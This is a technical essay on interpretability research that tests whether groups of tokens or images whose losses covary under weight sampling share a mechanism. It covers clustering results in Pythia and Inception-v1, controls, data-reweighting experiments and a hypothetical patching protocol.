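For natural data, Adam and colleagues computed the correlations between 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs in Inception-v1. ImageNet's 1,000 labels come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, so they could compare the groups with a known taxonomy. They excluded pairs with the same label from the neighbour search because such pairs can covary through the output weights alone.

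Animals and objects form the two main regions of the map, with fruit and vegetables between them. Dogs, primates, birds, crustaceans and musical instruments each have their own area. To measure this grouping, Adam and colleagues took each image's 30 most correlated neighbours and calculated how often the image and a neighbour shared a WordNet category at a given level. The lift is this rate divided by the rate for random pairs. If 30% of neighbours and 6% of random pairs shared a category (invented figures), the lift would be 5.

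The lift is above 1 and rises for images with more specific labels. It peaks at categories of intermediate breadth because nearly every pair shares a category near the root of the label hierarchy, while too few different labels share one near the leaves. The map develops from coarse to fine during training. It has almost no structure at the start, roughly separates animals from things by step 710, has a cluster of dogs by step 1,388, and reaches its final form by about step 5,298.

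This is good evidence that the correlations are not noise, but weaker evidence about mechanisms, because related animals also look alike. Any sensible measure of similarity between photographs would probably recover part of the hierarchy. Adam and colleagues did not compare the kernel with one based on the network's internal activations, and they call the relationship between the two kinds of similarity a key open question.

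Some individual neighbours are more suggestive of a shared mechanism. A fluffy fur coat is close to fluffy animals, and round objects are close to other round objects, which one would not expect from the taxonomy. A shared texture or shape detector is a natural explanation, and a researcher could look for one. At low values of $\gamma$, many neighbours match by colour instead, so the sampler settings affect which candidate mechanism a researcher would infer from the map.

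In another experiment, Adam and colleagues gave 1,000 random training images the wrong label and trained the network to convergence. The network has to memorise these images because their labels give it nothing general to learn. They expect memorisation to require more precise weights, so small weight changes should disturb the loss more. The mean loss variance was 2.138 for mislabelled images and 1.112 for the rest, and ranking images by variance separated the two groups with a ROC score of 95.8 out of 100.

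The score uses only the diagonal of the kernel, which is each image's covariance with itself, so it doesn't measure how pairs of images are related. The mislabelled images do form their own cluster on the map, but it is hard to see what mechanism they would share, since memorising that one photograph of a dog is labelled "teapot" doesn't help predict the next wrong label. They may be close together because the same disturbances damage all fragile predictions. If so, the cluster is real and useful for cleaning data, but it would be a mistake to read it as a shared computation, unless memorisation itself counts as one.

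### Word pairs in Pythia-2.8B

Kreer and colleagues looked for the tokens with the highest correlations in a language model, using text from the Pile and 5,000 draws in which only the attention weights varied. They found "She" paired with "elle", "3" with "three", and "objectives" with "goals", "motives" and "Maxim", the first piece of "Maximizing". In other examples, countries were paired with countries, years with years, and jargon with jargon.

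The pairs are interesting because the words look nothing alike. "She" and "elle" are separate vocabulary entries, and the runs held the unembedding fixed, so noise in shared output weights can't explain the correlation. It could arise because the same attention heads track whether the subject is a woman in both English and French text, or because the heads that matter recognise the start of a clause, where both words tend to appear.

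Kreer and colleagues present these pairs as illustrations and don't report how often a token's closest match is unrelated, so a reader can't tell whether "elle" is a typical result or a lucky one. Their test on whole passages gives some reason for caution, because most of the influence there came from tokens the passages shared. I would treat the pairs only as a reason to investigate particular heads.

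### A theory of why clusters form

*Towards Spectroscopy* reports the largest set of token groups so far and gives the only worked-out theory of why groups should appear. It describes each token by a vector of susceptibilities, one for each component of Pythia-14M, and looks for clusters among these vectors.

The theory starts from the text rather than the model. It arranges the true next-token probabilities in a matrix with a column for every context and a row for every possible next token. A singular value decomposition breaks this matrix into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over contexts with a pattern over next tokens, and its singular value measures its strength.

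The paper's toy example has three equally common contexts that all end in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first, and a newline always follows the second. After the third, each follows with probability ½. The first mode, with singular value 0.71, is the average of the two continuations. The second mode, with singular value 0.58, contrasts capitalised words with newlines, and the third context has zero weight in it.

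The propensity $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ multiplies the strength of context $x$ in context pattern $\alpha$ by the strength of next token $y$ in token pattern $\beta$. The susceptibility vector is then a weighted sum,

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi$$

where $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to a pair of patterns and $\bar\chi$ is a constant that makes the average zero. The propensities depend only on the text and the responses depend on the model. If $y$ follows $x$ for much the same reasons that $y'$ follows $x'$, the two tokens have similar propensities and their vectors are close. If the model has not learned a distinction, its response to that distinction is near zero and the tokens on either side of it merge.

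The equation is a change of coordinates, so it holds for any network, including an untrained one. To get clusters, the theory needs two further conditions. A few modes must dominate each token, and the matched terms, with $\alpha = \beta$, must matter more than the others. The toy example doesn't meet the second condition, as its propensities show:

| Context and next token | $s_{11}$ | $s_{12}$ | $s_{21}$ | $s_{22}$ |
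|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital context, capital | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Newline context, newline | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ambiguous context, capital | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous context, newline | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows have identical matched terms, $s_{11}$ and $s_{22}$, so a model that responded only to matched pairs would put capitals and newlines in one cluster. Pythia-14M has separate clusters for them, which prompted the example. The mixed terms must therefore separate the two in the toy language, and the paper's account of one cluster per mode is incomplete.

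The theory implies that similar reasons give similar vectors. But very different mixtures of reasons can also produce nearly the same vector, because each vector here has only 32 entries and a language has vastly more pairs of patterns.

### Finding 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

The data are 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile. The clustering works as follows.

1. Standardise each component's scores, then subtract each token's mean across components to remove the nearly uniform pattern.
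2. Connect each token to its 45 nearest neighbours. Closer neighbours get heavier connections, on a scale that adapts to how crowded the region is.
3. Pick a random token as a seed and rank the tokens around it with personalised PageRank. This simulates a walk along the connections that jumps back to the seed with probability 0.001 at each step, and ranks tokens by how often the walk visits them.
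4. Go down the ranking and cut it where the tokens above the cut have the lowest conductance, the share of their total connection weight that leads outside the set.
5. If the cut keeps more than 99% of the ranked tokens, treat the seed as part of the dense main body of the data and discard everything the walk reached. If it keeps fewer than 20, discard the seed alone. Otherwise record a cluster and remove its tokens.
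6. Repeat with new seeds until fewer than 0.1% of the tokens remain.

If a set has a total connection weight of 1,000 and 100 of that leads outside the set, its conductance is 0.1. A random set has a conductance of about 1, because nearly all its connections lead outside it.

The procedure found 510 clusters with an average of 976 tokens. Together they cover at most about 498,000 tokens, or 64% of the data. The rest are mostly in the main body, which the clusters don't describe. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, wrote the labels, and the researchers reviewed them. They judged that a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens in most of 30 randomly sampled clusters.

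Many clusters separate uses of the same symbol. An asterisk for multiplication is in a different cluster from one that marks italics, and the slash has separate clusters for fractions, dates and file paths. Closing parentheses, the class of token C, have separate clusters for function arguments, citations, numbers in technical text and other uses. Other clusters group different tokens. The letters h, u, y, o and w share a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign, and "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject.

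Token identity accounts for much of the clustering, but not all of it. The average entropy of the tokens within a cluster is 1.23, which is equivalent to two to four equally common tokens, depending on the unit of entropy, which the paper doesn't state.

*Towards Spectroscopy* takes the separation of identical symbols as a sign of distinct mechanisms, but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that the heads respond differently to the two uses. The text around an asterisk in an algebra problem is very different from the text around one in a forum post, so a head that mostly detects mathematical text could separate them without any mechanism for asterisks. The paper doesn't identify the weights behind the clusters' computations. Tokens can also have similar susceptibilities without their losses covarying, as the earlier one-weight example showed.

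The paper also links clusters into networks, connecting two clusters when tokens from one often appear in the contexts of the other. For HTML, there are clusters for the opening angle bracket, the tag name, the attribute, the end of the tag, and the matching closing tag. The links between clusters reflect the order of text, and the paper does not show that the computations for one cluster feed those for the next.

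### How much the clusters depend on the method and the model

*Towards Spectroscopy* checked its clusters against features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. No sparse autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so the paper used features from three layers of Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features per layer.

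A feature matches a cluster if it is unusually active on at least 80% of a sample of up to 30 tokens from the cluster. "Unusually active" means at or above both a fixed floor and the 90th percentile of the feature's activity in the surrounding 60 tokens. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) have a match. For the cluster of opening brackets after function names in algebra problems, the matching feature was active on 93.3% of the cluster's tokens and 4.3% of tokens from other clusters. Nearly all the matched features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters.

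Because the baselines are low, the matched features probably don't fire on everything. But many clusters consist of one symbol in one setting, and a feature for that symbol is easy to find among nearly 100,000 candidates. The paper doesn't compare the clusters with groups made by a simple rule, such as "all opening brackets in algebra problems", which might match features just as often. It also warns against reading much into the match rate, because several features are usually active on a token, while each token gets only one cluster.

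Patterns in the text are also as good an explanation as mechanisms for agreement between two methods on a different model. They could explain the results on larger models too. When the researchers rebuilt the neighbour graph from the susceptibilities of five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion weights, the Pythia-14M clusters still had much lower conductance than random sets. These models have different numbers of heads and presumably different circuits, but they were all trained on the Pile. Clustering the larger models from scratch gave only 241 to 358 clusters, perhaps because the sampling was noisier or because the method handles their structure less well.

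The one control that bears on the model uses Gaussian-noise draws ($n\beta = 0$), which have no preference for low loss. Clustering these draws gave 288 clusters, with an average of 567 tokens and an entropy of 0.94, and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. The preference for low loss therefore adds detail, but more than half as many clusters appear without it, so a sensible cluster is not in itself evidence for the theory of the posterior.

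### The earlier approach: clustering by gradient

Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, had already grouped tokens by how a language model handles them. I rely on the account of their work in *Towards Spectroscopy*. They computed the gradient of the loss on each token and applied spectral clustering, which divides data using the leading eigenvectors of a similarity matrix. They hoped to find quanta, the discrete units of ability they think a network learns one at a time. Most of their clusters involve predicting the same token, with exceptions such as newlines in text with a fixed line length. Pythia-14M also has a susceptibility cluster for those newlines.

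Gradients describe the slope of the loss at one setting of the weights, so they take far less compute than sampling. But they ignore curvature, which is why they ranked the pairs in the earlier three-token example differently from the loss correlations. Gradient directions also can't be compared when a token's loss is at its minimum, because the gradient is zero. For example, two tokens with loss $\tfrac12 a^2$ both have zero gradient at $a = 0$, but their losses have a correlation of 1.

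Gradients also depend on arbitrary details of how the network stores a computation. For example, suppose a network has output $ab\,x_1 + cd\,x_2$, and one token uses both paths equally while another uses only the first. With all four weights at 1, the cosine between the tokens' gradients is 0.71. Changing $a$ to 4 and $b$ to ¼ raises the cosine to 0.94 without changing any predictions. To first order, the loss correlation stays near 0.71 when the loss term dominates the posterior, because the steeper gradient along the first path comes with proportionally more curvature. When $\gamma$ dominates, the correlation changes as the cosine does.

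*Towards Spectroscopy* says that gradient and susceptibility clustering would be formally related if the loss landscape were not degenerate. For real networks, the most important comparison would test which kind of cluster better matches circuits that researchers have identified independently, but nobody has published it. Marks and colleagues (2025) did start from gradient clusters, made with Michaud and colleagues' technique, and used sparse-autoencoder features to look for the circuit behind each one.

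## Testing whether a group of tokens shares a mechanism

Tokens whose losses vary together might share a mechanism, but they might only have the same next token, come from the same kind of document, or have losses that are sensitive to most changes in the weights. The checks below are in order of increasing effort. The early ones need only more sampling, and the last ones require altering or retraining the network.

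### Noise in the output weights

Noise in the output weights makes the losses on all inputs with the same label rise and fall together. For example, a draw that lowers the score for "goldfish" raises the loss on every goldfish photograph. Adam and colleagues could recover the labels from these correlated losses even when the network was untrained.

A small amount of noise can produce a high correlation. Suppose the loss on each photograph is the sum of a part common to all photographs with the same label and an independent part, both with variance $\sigma^2$. The losses on two photographs with the same label then have a covariance of $\sigma^2$ and a variance of $2\sigma^2$ each, so their correlation is 0.5. If the common part has four times the variance of the independent part, the correlation is 0.8.

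In a language model, a group of closing brackets, such as the class containing token C, is fully subject to this artefact. Tokens A and B have different next tokens, "Quill" and "lattice", but the output weights can still link them. Suppose that in both contexts the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.4 and "the" a probability of 0.6. Slightly raising the score of "the" raises both losses at a rate of 0.6, and raising the score of either correct word lowers its own loss at the same rate. If noise shifts the three scores independently, each with variance $\sigma^2$ and by the same amount in both contexts, the covariance of the losses is $0.36\,\sigma^2$ and each variance is $0.72\,\sigma^2$. The correlation is again 0.5, even though the two tokens share only the wrong answer "the". Real noise in the output weights has this effect to the extent that the network's final internal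 states are similar in the two contexts.

Three controls are available, and they don't catch the same things.

- Run the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network. Any group that appears there is an artefact of the architecture or the sampler. When Adam and colleagues did this with same-label links removed, the map had no structure apart from a handful of outliers, which they left unexplained.
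- Hold the output weights fixed. This removes both the same-label effect and the common-rival effect at the source. Adam and colleagues report no such run, although Kreer and colleagues' attention-only runs on Pythia-2.8B had this property.
- Delete pairs with the same label, as Adam and colleagues did before drawing their maps. This leaves the common-rival effect in place. It is also useless for asking whether closing parentheses share a mechanism, because it deletes every pair in the group.

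### The scale of the sampling

Groups can also change with the localization strength $\gamma$. Adam and colleagues measured this on Inception-v1 by calculating the lift of an image's neighbours for both colour and WordNet category. To define colour, they averaged the red, green and blue values over each image's pixels and grouped the images by these averages.

At $\gamma = 100$, neighbouring images had similar colours. The least correlated images also followed a colour pattern, and blue images had very low correlations with orange ones. At $\gamma = 1{,}300$, the colour patterns had mostly disappeared, and neighbours were much more likely to belong to related categories.

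Sampling noise can explain part of this. The sweep used five chains of 1,200 draws with a step size of $10^{-4}$. In flat directions, assuming the plain update, those 6,000 draws are equivalent to about 30 independent ones at $\gamma = 100$ and about 400 at $\gamma = 1{,}300$. The category structure may therefore be present at low $\gamma$ but hard to see. But noise in the estimates should not sort photographs by colour, so the opposition between blue and orange looks like a real dependence on weights that respond to colour balance. These weights are perhaps in the early layers, though nobody has traced the effect to particular weights.

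If so, the colour groups and the category groups are both real, at different resolutions. A flat direction has a standard deviation of 0.1 at $\gamma = 100$ and 0.028 at $\gamma = 1{,}300$, so the two runs perturb the network by quite different amounts. The category groups look more intelligent, but that doesn't make them the correct answer. A high $\gamma$ brings the correlations close to plain gradient similarity, so the tidier category map may reveal less beyond what a method that needs less compute would find.

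Two further experiments would help separate these explanations. The first computes the groups from two independent sets of chains at each $\gamma$. If the groups differ between the two sets, the difference is noise. If they agree at each $\gamma$ but change as $\gamma$ changes, the change reflects resolution. The second experiment raises $n\beta$ along with $\gamma$. Adam and colleagues kept $n\beta$ at 20, so a run with $\gamma = 1{,}300$ and $n\beta = 260$ has the same ratio of $\gamma$ to $n\beta$ as their run at $\gamma = 100$ but stays closer to the trained weights. If the colour groups return, gradients and curvature are enough to produce them; otherwise, the groups depend on larger changes to the weights.

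A group that appears across the whole range of $\gamma$ is the best candidate for sharing a mechanism. I would still keep a group that appears reliably at only one scale, but I would state that scale in any claim about it.

### Surface form, frequency and fragile predictions

The clusters in *Towards Spectroscopy* separate different uses of many tokens other than asterisks and slashes. A full stop inside a decimal number belongs to a different cluster from one that ends a sentence. The dollar sign that opens a LaTeX formula and the one that closes it are in separate clusters, and so are "00" in a time of day and "00" in a hexadecimal number. One cluster contains several forms of the closing quotation mark, with and without a comma or full stop attached, while closing quotation marks in code are mostly in other clusters.

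Still, a head that only registers "this is code" would separate the two kinds of quotation mark. To rule this out, a researcher needs controls that match the group on everything except the proposed mechanism. For each token in the group, the control should have:

- the same next token, or one of similar frequency;
- a similar loss and a similar variance of the loss;
- the same source, such as patents or code;
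- a similar position in the text.

Differences in token position can confound a comparison with a control sample. Baker and colleagues found that susceptibilities tend to rise with context length, most steeply in heads 1:0 to 1:5 of their two-layer model once the context exceeds about ten tokens. They suggest that longer contexts contain more repeated pairs for these heads to suppress. An induction token can only occur after the phrase it repeats, so a random control sample will sit earlier in the text on average, and position alone will make its susceptibilities differ.

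Suppose the average correlation is 0.30 within a group of induction tokens, 0.05 between random tokens and 0.24 within the matched controls (invented numbers). The induction group's average is 0.25 higher than that of random tokens, but only the 0.06 by which it exceeds the matched controls could reflect induction.

Matching on variance deals with tokens whose predictions are fragile. Some draws land further from the trained network's behaviour than others, and on those draws fragile predictions of every kind get worse together. Normalizing to correlations fixes the scale of the losses and leaves this shared movement alone. One remedy is to calculate the partial correlation given the average loss $\bar L$ of each draw:

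$$\frac{r_{ij} - r_i r_j}{\sqrt{(1-r_i^2)(1-r_j^2)}}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between two tokens' losses, and $r_i$ and $r_j$ are their correlations with $\bar L$. If both tokens have a correlation of 0.6 with the average loss, a raw correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.14/0.64, or about 0.22. The adjustment also removes any mechanism that most tokens use, which is acceptable when the claim concerns a specialised one.

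### Restricting the weights to particular heads

If a group of tokens shares a mechanism, some part of the network must implement it. If the correlation within the group comes from an identifiable set of heads, it should persist when SGLD varies only those heads and mostly disappear when SGLD varies only the others. If the correlation is spread evenly over the network, it more likely comes from general-purpose weights than from a shared mechanism.

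In Baker and colleagues' model, five of the 16 attention heads form the induction circuit. All heads have the same number of weights, so if the covariance between induction tokens were spread evenly, those five would account for about 31% of it. A share of 80% would be good evidence of a localized cause. The heads' individual shares need not add up to 100%, because heads in layer 1 take the output of heads in layer 0 as input. It therefore helps to vary the five heads together as well as one at a time.

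The comparison must again be with matched controls, since nearly every head responds to induction tokens in some way. On patent text, Baker and colleagues found that the scores for these tokens shift upwards on heads 1:0 to 1:5 and, to a lesser extent, on the induction head 1:6. *Patterning* reports that the raw scores on induction tokens are positive for all heads, and that the induction heads differ from the others in magnitude. Many groups of tokens would therefore pass a test that checked only for consistent scores on 1:6 and 1:7.

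### Reweighting the training data

The checks so far leave the trained network unchanged. *Patterning*, by George Wang and Daniel Murfet of the research organisation Timaeus, tests susceptibilities by changing what the network learns.

The susceptibility matrix $\chi$ predicts how the components respond when some tokens get slightly more weight in training. Writing the reweighting as $dh$ and the response as $d\mu$, the prediction is $d\mu = \chi\,dh$. The experiments run it backwards. They fix a desired response and solve for the smallest reweighting that should produce it,

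$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\, d\mu$$

where $\chi^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $\chi$. When the desired response is one of the matrix's singular vectors over heads, the answer is the matching singular vector over tokens, up to a scale factor. To strengthen the group of heads in the second component, which includes the induction circuit, one therefore gives more weight to the tokens that score strongly on the same component. In a passage about an enzyme, the strongest scores fall on rare biological terms, but only from their second appearance onwards.

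The researchers scored enough text for about 4,000 training steps and reused it for up to about 20,000 steps, well past the point where the circuit normally forms. Tokens scoring below −2 got a new weight in the loss, tokens scoring above 0 kept a weight of 1, and the weight changed linearly in between. For example, when the new weight was 4, a token with a score of −1 got a weight of 2.5. They trained four networks at each of four settings.

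| Weight on strongly scoring tokens | Induction heads at the end | Variance explained by the second component (one network) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 0.98% |
| 1 (normal training) | One, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed earlier than normal | 2.88% |
| 4 | Formed earlier, often three | 2.16% |

With a weight of 0, the heads' scores on induction tokens were also about a tenth of their size in normal training. The variance share seems to depend more on whether the circuit exists than on how strong it is, since it was lower with a weight of 4 than in normal training.

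As a side effect, removing the strongly scoring tokens changed the heads' average scores on word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. On the original text, the normally trained network had the lowest loss of the four networks compared, and the one trained with a weight of 0 had the highest. Scoring the tokens took about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times the compute needed to train the network once.

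The experiment shows that tokens the method grouped together, without any rule about repeated text, causally control whether the induction circuit forms during training. It is weaker evidence that susceptibilities were needed to find those tokens. The only baseline is unmodified training, with no control that gives the same total weight to matched tokens. Lee and colleagues also changed when induction heads formed, using tokens picked by a simple rule about repetition. If training doesn't reward a network for continuing repeated phrases, the network is unlikely to learn to do so, whichever method found the phrases.

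A sharper experiment would reweight three groups of tokens in separate arms: tokens that score strongly but don't repeat anything, repeated tokens with weak scores, and matched tokens that meet neither criterion. If only the repeated tokens speed up the circuit, the scores are an indirect way of finding repetition. If the strongly scoring tokens without repetition also speed it up, the scores contain information that isn't apparent from the text alone.

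The experiment also doesn't fully support the claim about groups. It shows that these tokens help build the circuit during training, but the finished network may not use the circuit for each of them.

The researchers also ran two simpler interventions as sanity checks of the approach and looked at how each changed the map of tokens. In the first, they retrained the network on text in which they had replaced runs of spaces with single spaces, and the fin of spacing tokens scattered. In the second, they replaced half of all closing curly brackets with runs of one to 50 brackets, and a new fin appeared, with its tokens ordered by the number of preceding brackets. These fins follow patterns in the data. It remains open whether the network counts the spaces, as Wang and colleagues proposed, because changing the text would alter the map whether or not it does.

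### Steering between two solutions

The other main experiment in *Patterning* tests whether susceptibilities can be used to select between two algorithms that fit the training data equally well. Small transformers learn to classify whether strings of up to 40 parentheses are correctly nested. The training set leaves out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are badly nested. A network can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Its answers on the omitted strings show which rule it learned, because it accepts them only if it compares counts.

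Both solutions have essentially zero loss, so in the Bayesian theory the preference between them depends on their local learning coefficients. With $n$ examples, a difference of $\Delta\lambda$ between the coefficients multiplies the odds of the solution with the lower coefficient by about $n^{\Delta\lambda}$. For the 200,000 examples in the training set, a difference of only 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 3.4. To push training towards counting, one can add examples that raise the nesting solution's coefficient without changing the counting solution's.

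To find such examples, the researchers scored 1,024 training strings on 30 networks from an earlier study. They averaged the scores over the three networks that most clearly checked nesting and over the three that most clearly counted, then looked for the largest gaps between the two averages. "Almost nested" strings, such as "(())))", which would be correct without the last two parentheses, were at one extreme, and "almost equal" strings, in which the counts differ by two, were at the other. Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them gives the network no direct evidence about which rule is right.

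They then generated more strings of each type, put several copies of them in the training set in place of other incorrect strings, and trained 100 networks on each version.

| Training set | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| 18,300 almost nested strings, two copies each | 0.004 |
| 19,000 almost equal strings, four copies each | 0.497 |

All 100 networks trained with the almost nested strings learned to count. The almost equal strings moved the average in the opposite direction, but by less.

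The learning coefficients make the second success less convincing. As predicted, extra almost nested strings raised the nesting solution's coefficient and barely changed the counting solution's. Extra almost equal strings were meant to raise the counting solution's coefficient, but they lowered both coefficients, and the nesting solution's fell more. The networks therefore moved in the intended direction, but for a reason the theory had not predicted. The researchers tentatively attribute this mismatch to the size of the change to the data, since the equation covers only infinitesimal changes.

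This experiment also has no control with an equal number of other unusual strings, so it can't show that the susceptibilities work better than an educated guess. It does show that susceptibilities can identify examples that change which algorithm a network learns, even when both algorithms give the same answers on those examples. The scores are for whole networks and whole strings, so the result is not direct evidence about groups of tokens within one model.

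### Ablation and patching

Removing parts of the trained network is a more direct test of a shared mechanism. If a group of tokens depends on certain heads, removing those heads should raise the loss on the group more than on the control tokens.

Baker and colleagues compared the susceptibilities of individual tokens with the damage from ablation and found almost no relation. In a sample of legal text scored for head 1:4, repeated phrases stand out with positive susceptibilities, which Baker and colleagues interpret as suppression, but they don't stand out in the ablation results. If the head were suppressing repeated phrases, we would expect removing it to lower the loss on them.

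A small change in loss after ablating a head doesn't prove that the head played no role, because later layers sometimes compensate for the missing head (self-repair). The methods also agree better at the level of whole heads, as with the bracket heads. But they don't agree at the level of tokens, which is the level that matters for a claim about a group of tokens.

Activation patching is a more precise alternative. A researcher runs the network on two texts that differ in one detail, copies the output of chosen heads from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's prediction changes to match the first. Adam and colleagues report no patching on their groups, and neither does *Patterning*. These experiments all come from Timaeus and its collaborators, and the papers report no outside replication.

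### A hypothetical protocol for induction tokens and brackets

The following protocol is hypothetical and unpublished, and its thresholds are invented. It uses the two-layer transformer with three million weights because earlier work located that model's induction circuit. It tests whether induction tokens share a mechanism in heads 0:1, 0:4, 0:5, 1:6 and 1:7, and whether closing parentheses rely on a different mechanism that involves heads 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5.

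The researcher first chooses four sets of 500 tokens, with at most one token per document in each set.

- The induction tokens follow Baker and colleagues' definition. Each completes a pair of tokens that occurred earlier in the same text, the second token follows the first less than 5% of the time in general, and neither is very common, like "the" or a comma. All 500 have different next tokens.
- Their controls are equally well predicted tokens at similar positions, in text where the pair did not occur before.
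- The bracket tokens are closing parentheses with an opening partner. None of them completes a repeated phrase, since such a token could use both mechanisms.
- Their controls are closing parentheses without a partner, as in a list numbered "a)" and "b)".

*Patterning* sampled this network with a step size of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ and $\gamma = 300$, using four chains of 300 draws. In flat directions, these give only about 55 independent draws, so the protocol uses 20 chains of 1,100 draws, which give about 1,000. The output weights stay fixed throughout.

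1. Compute the average partial correlation within each set, on the trained network and on an untrained copy. The claim fails if the untrained copy produces more than half of the trained network's correlation.
2. Compare each group with its controls. The claim fails if the excess is below 0.05, however high the raw correlation is.
3. Repeat at $\gamma = 100$ and $\gamma = 1{,}000$ with new chains. If the excess appears at only one value, the claim shrinks to that scale.
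4. Vary only the five heads of the induction circuit, then five heads outside it. The induction tokens should keep most of their excess in the first case and lose most of it in the second. The bracket tokens should not. If both groups keep their excess in the circuit heads, the claim of separate mechanisms fails.
5. Patch the heads. For the induction tokens, pair a text like "Harlan Quill sold the mill, and Harlan" with a copy in which the surname is "Reed", using names that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. Copy the outputs of 1:6 and 1:7 at the last position from the "Reed" run into the "Quill" run. The prediction should move towards "Reed". For the brackets, pair a text containing an open parenthesis with one containing an open square bracket, and copy the outputs of 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5. The prediction should move from ")" towards "]".

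The last step matters most. If copying the two induction heads moves the prediction for A most of the way to the other name but leaves the prediction for B unchanged, then A and B do not share those heads, even if their losses have a correlation of 0.9. If the copying moves the bracket predictions as much as the surname predictions, the two groups are not separate. A weak effect on every token would be harder to interpret, because self-repair could hide a real dependence. In that case, the researcher should patch all five circuit heads together before giving up the claim.
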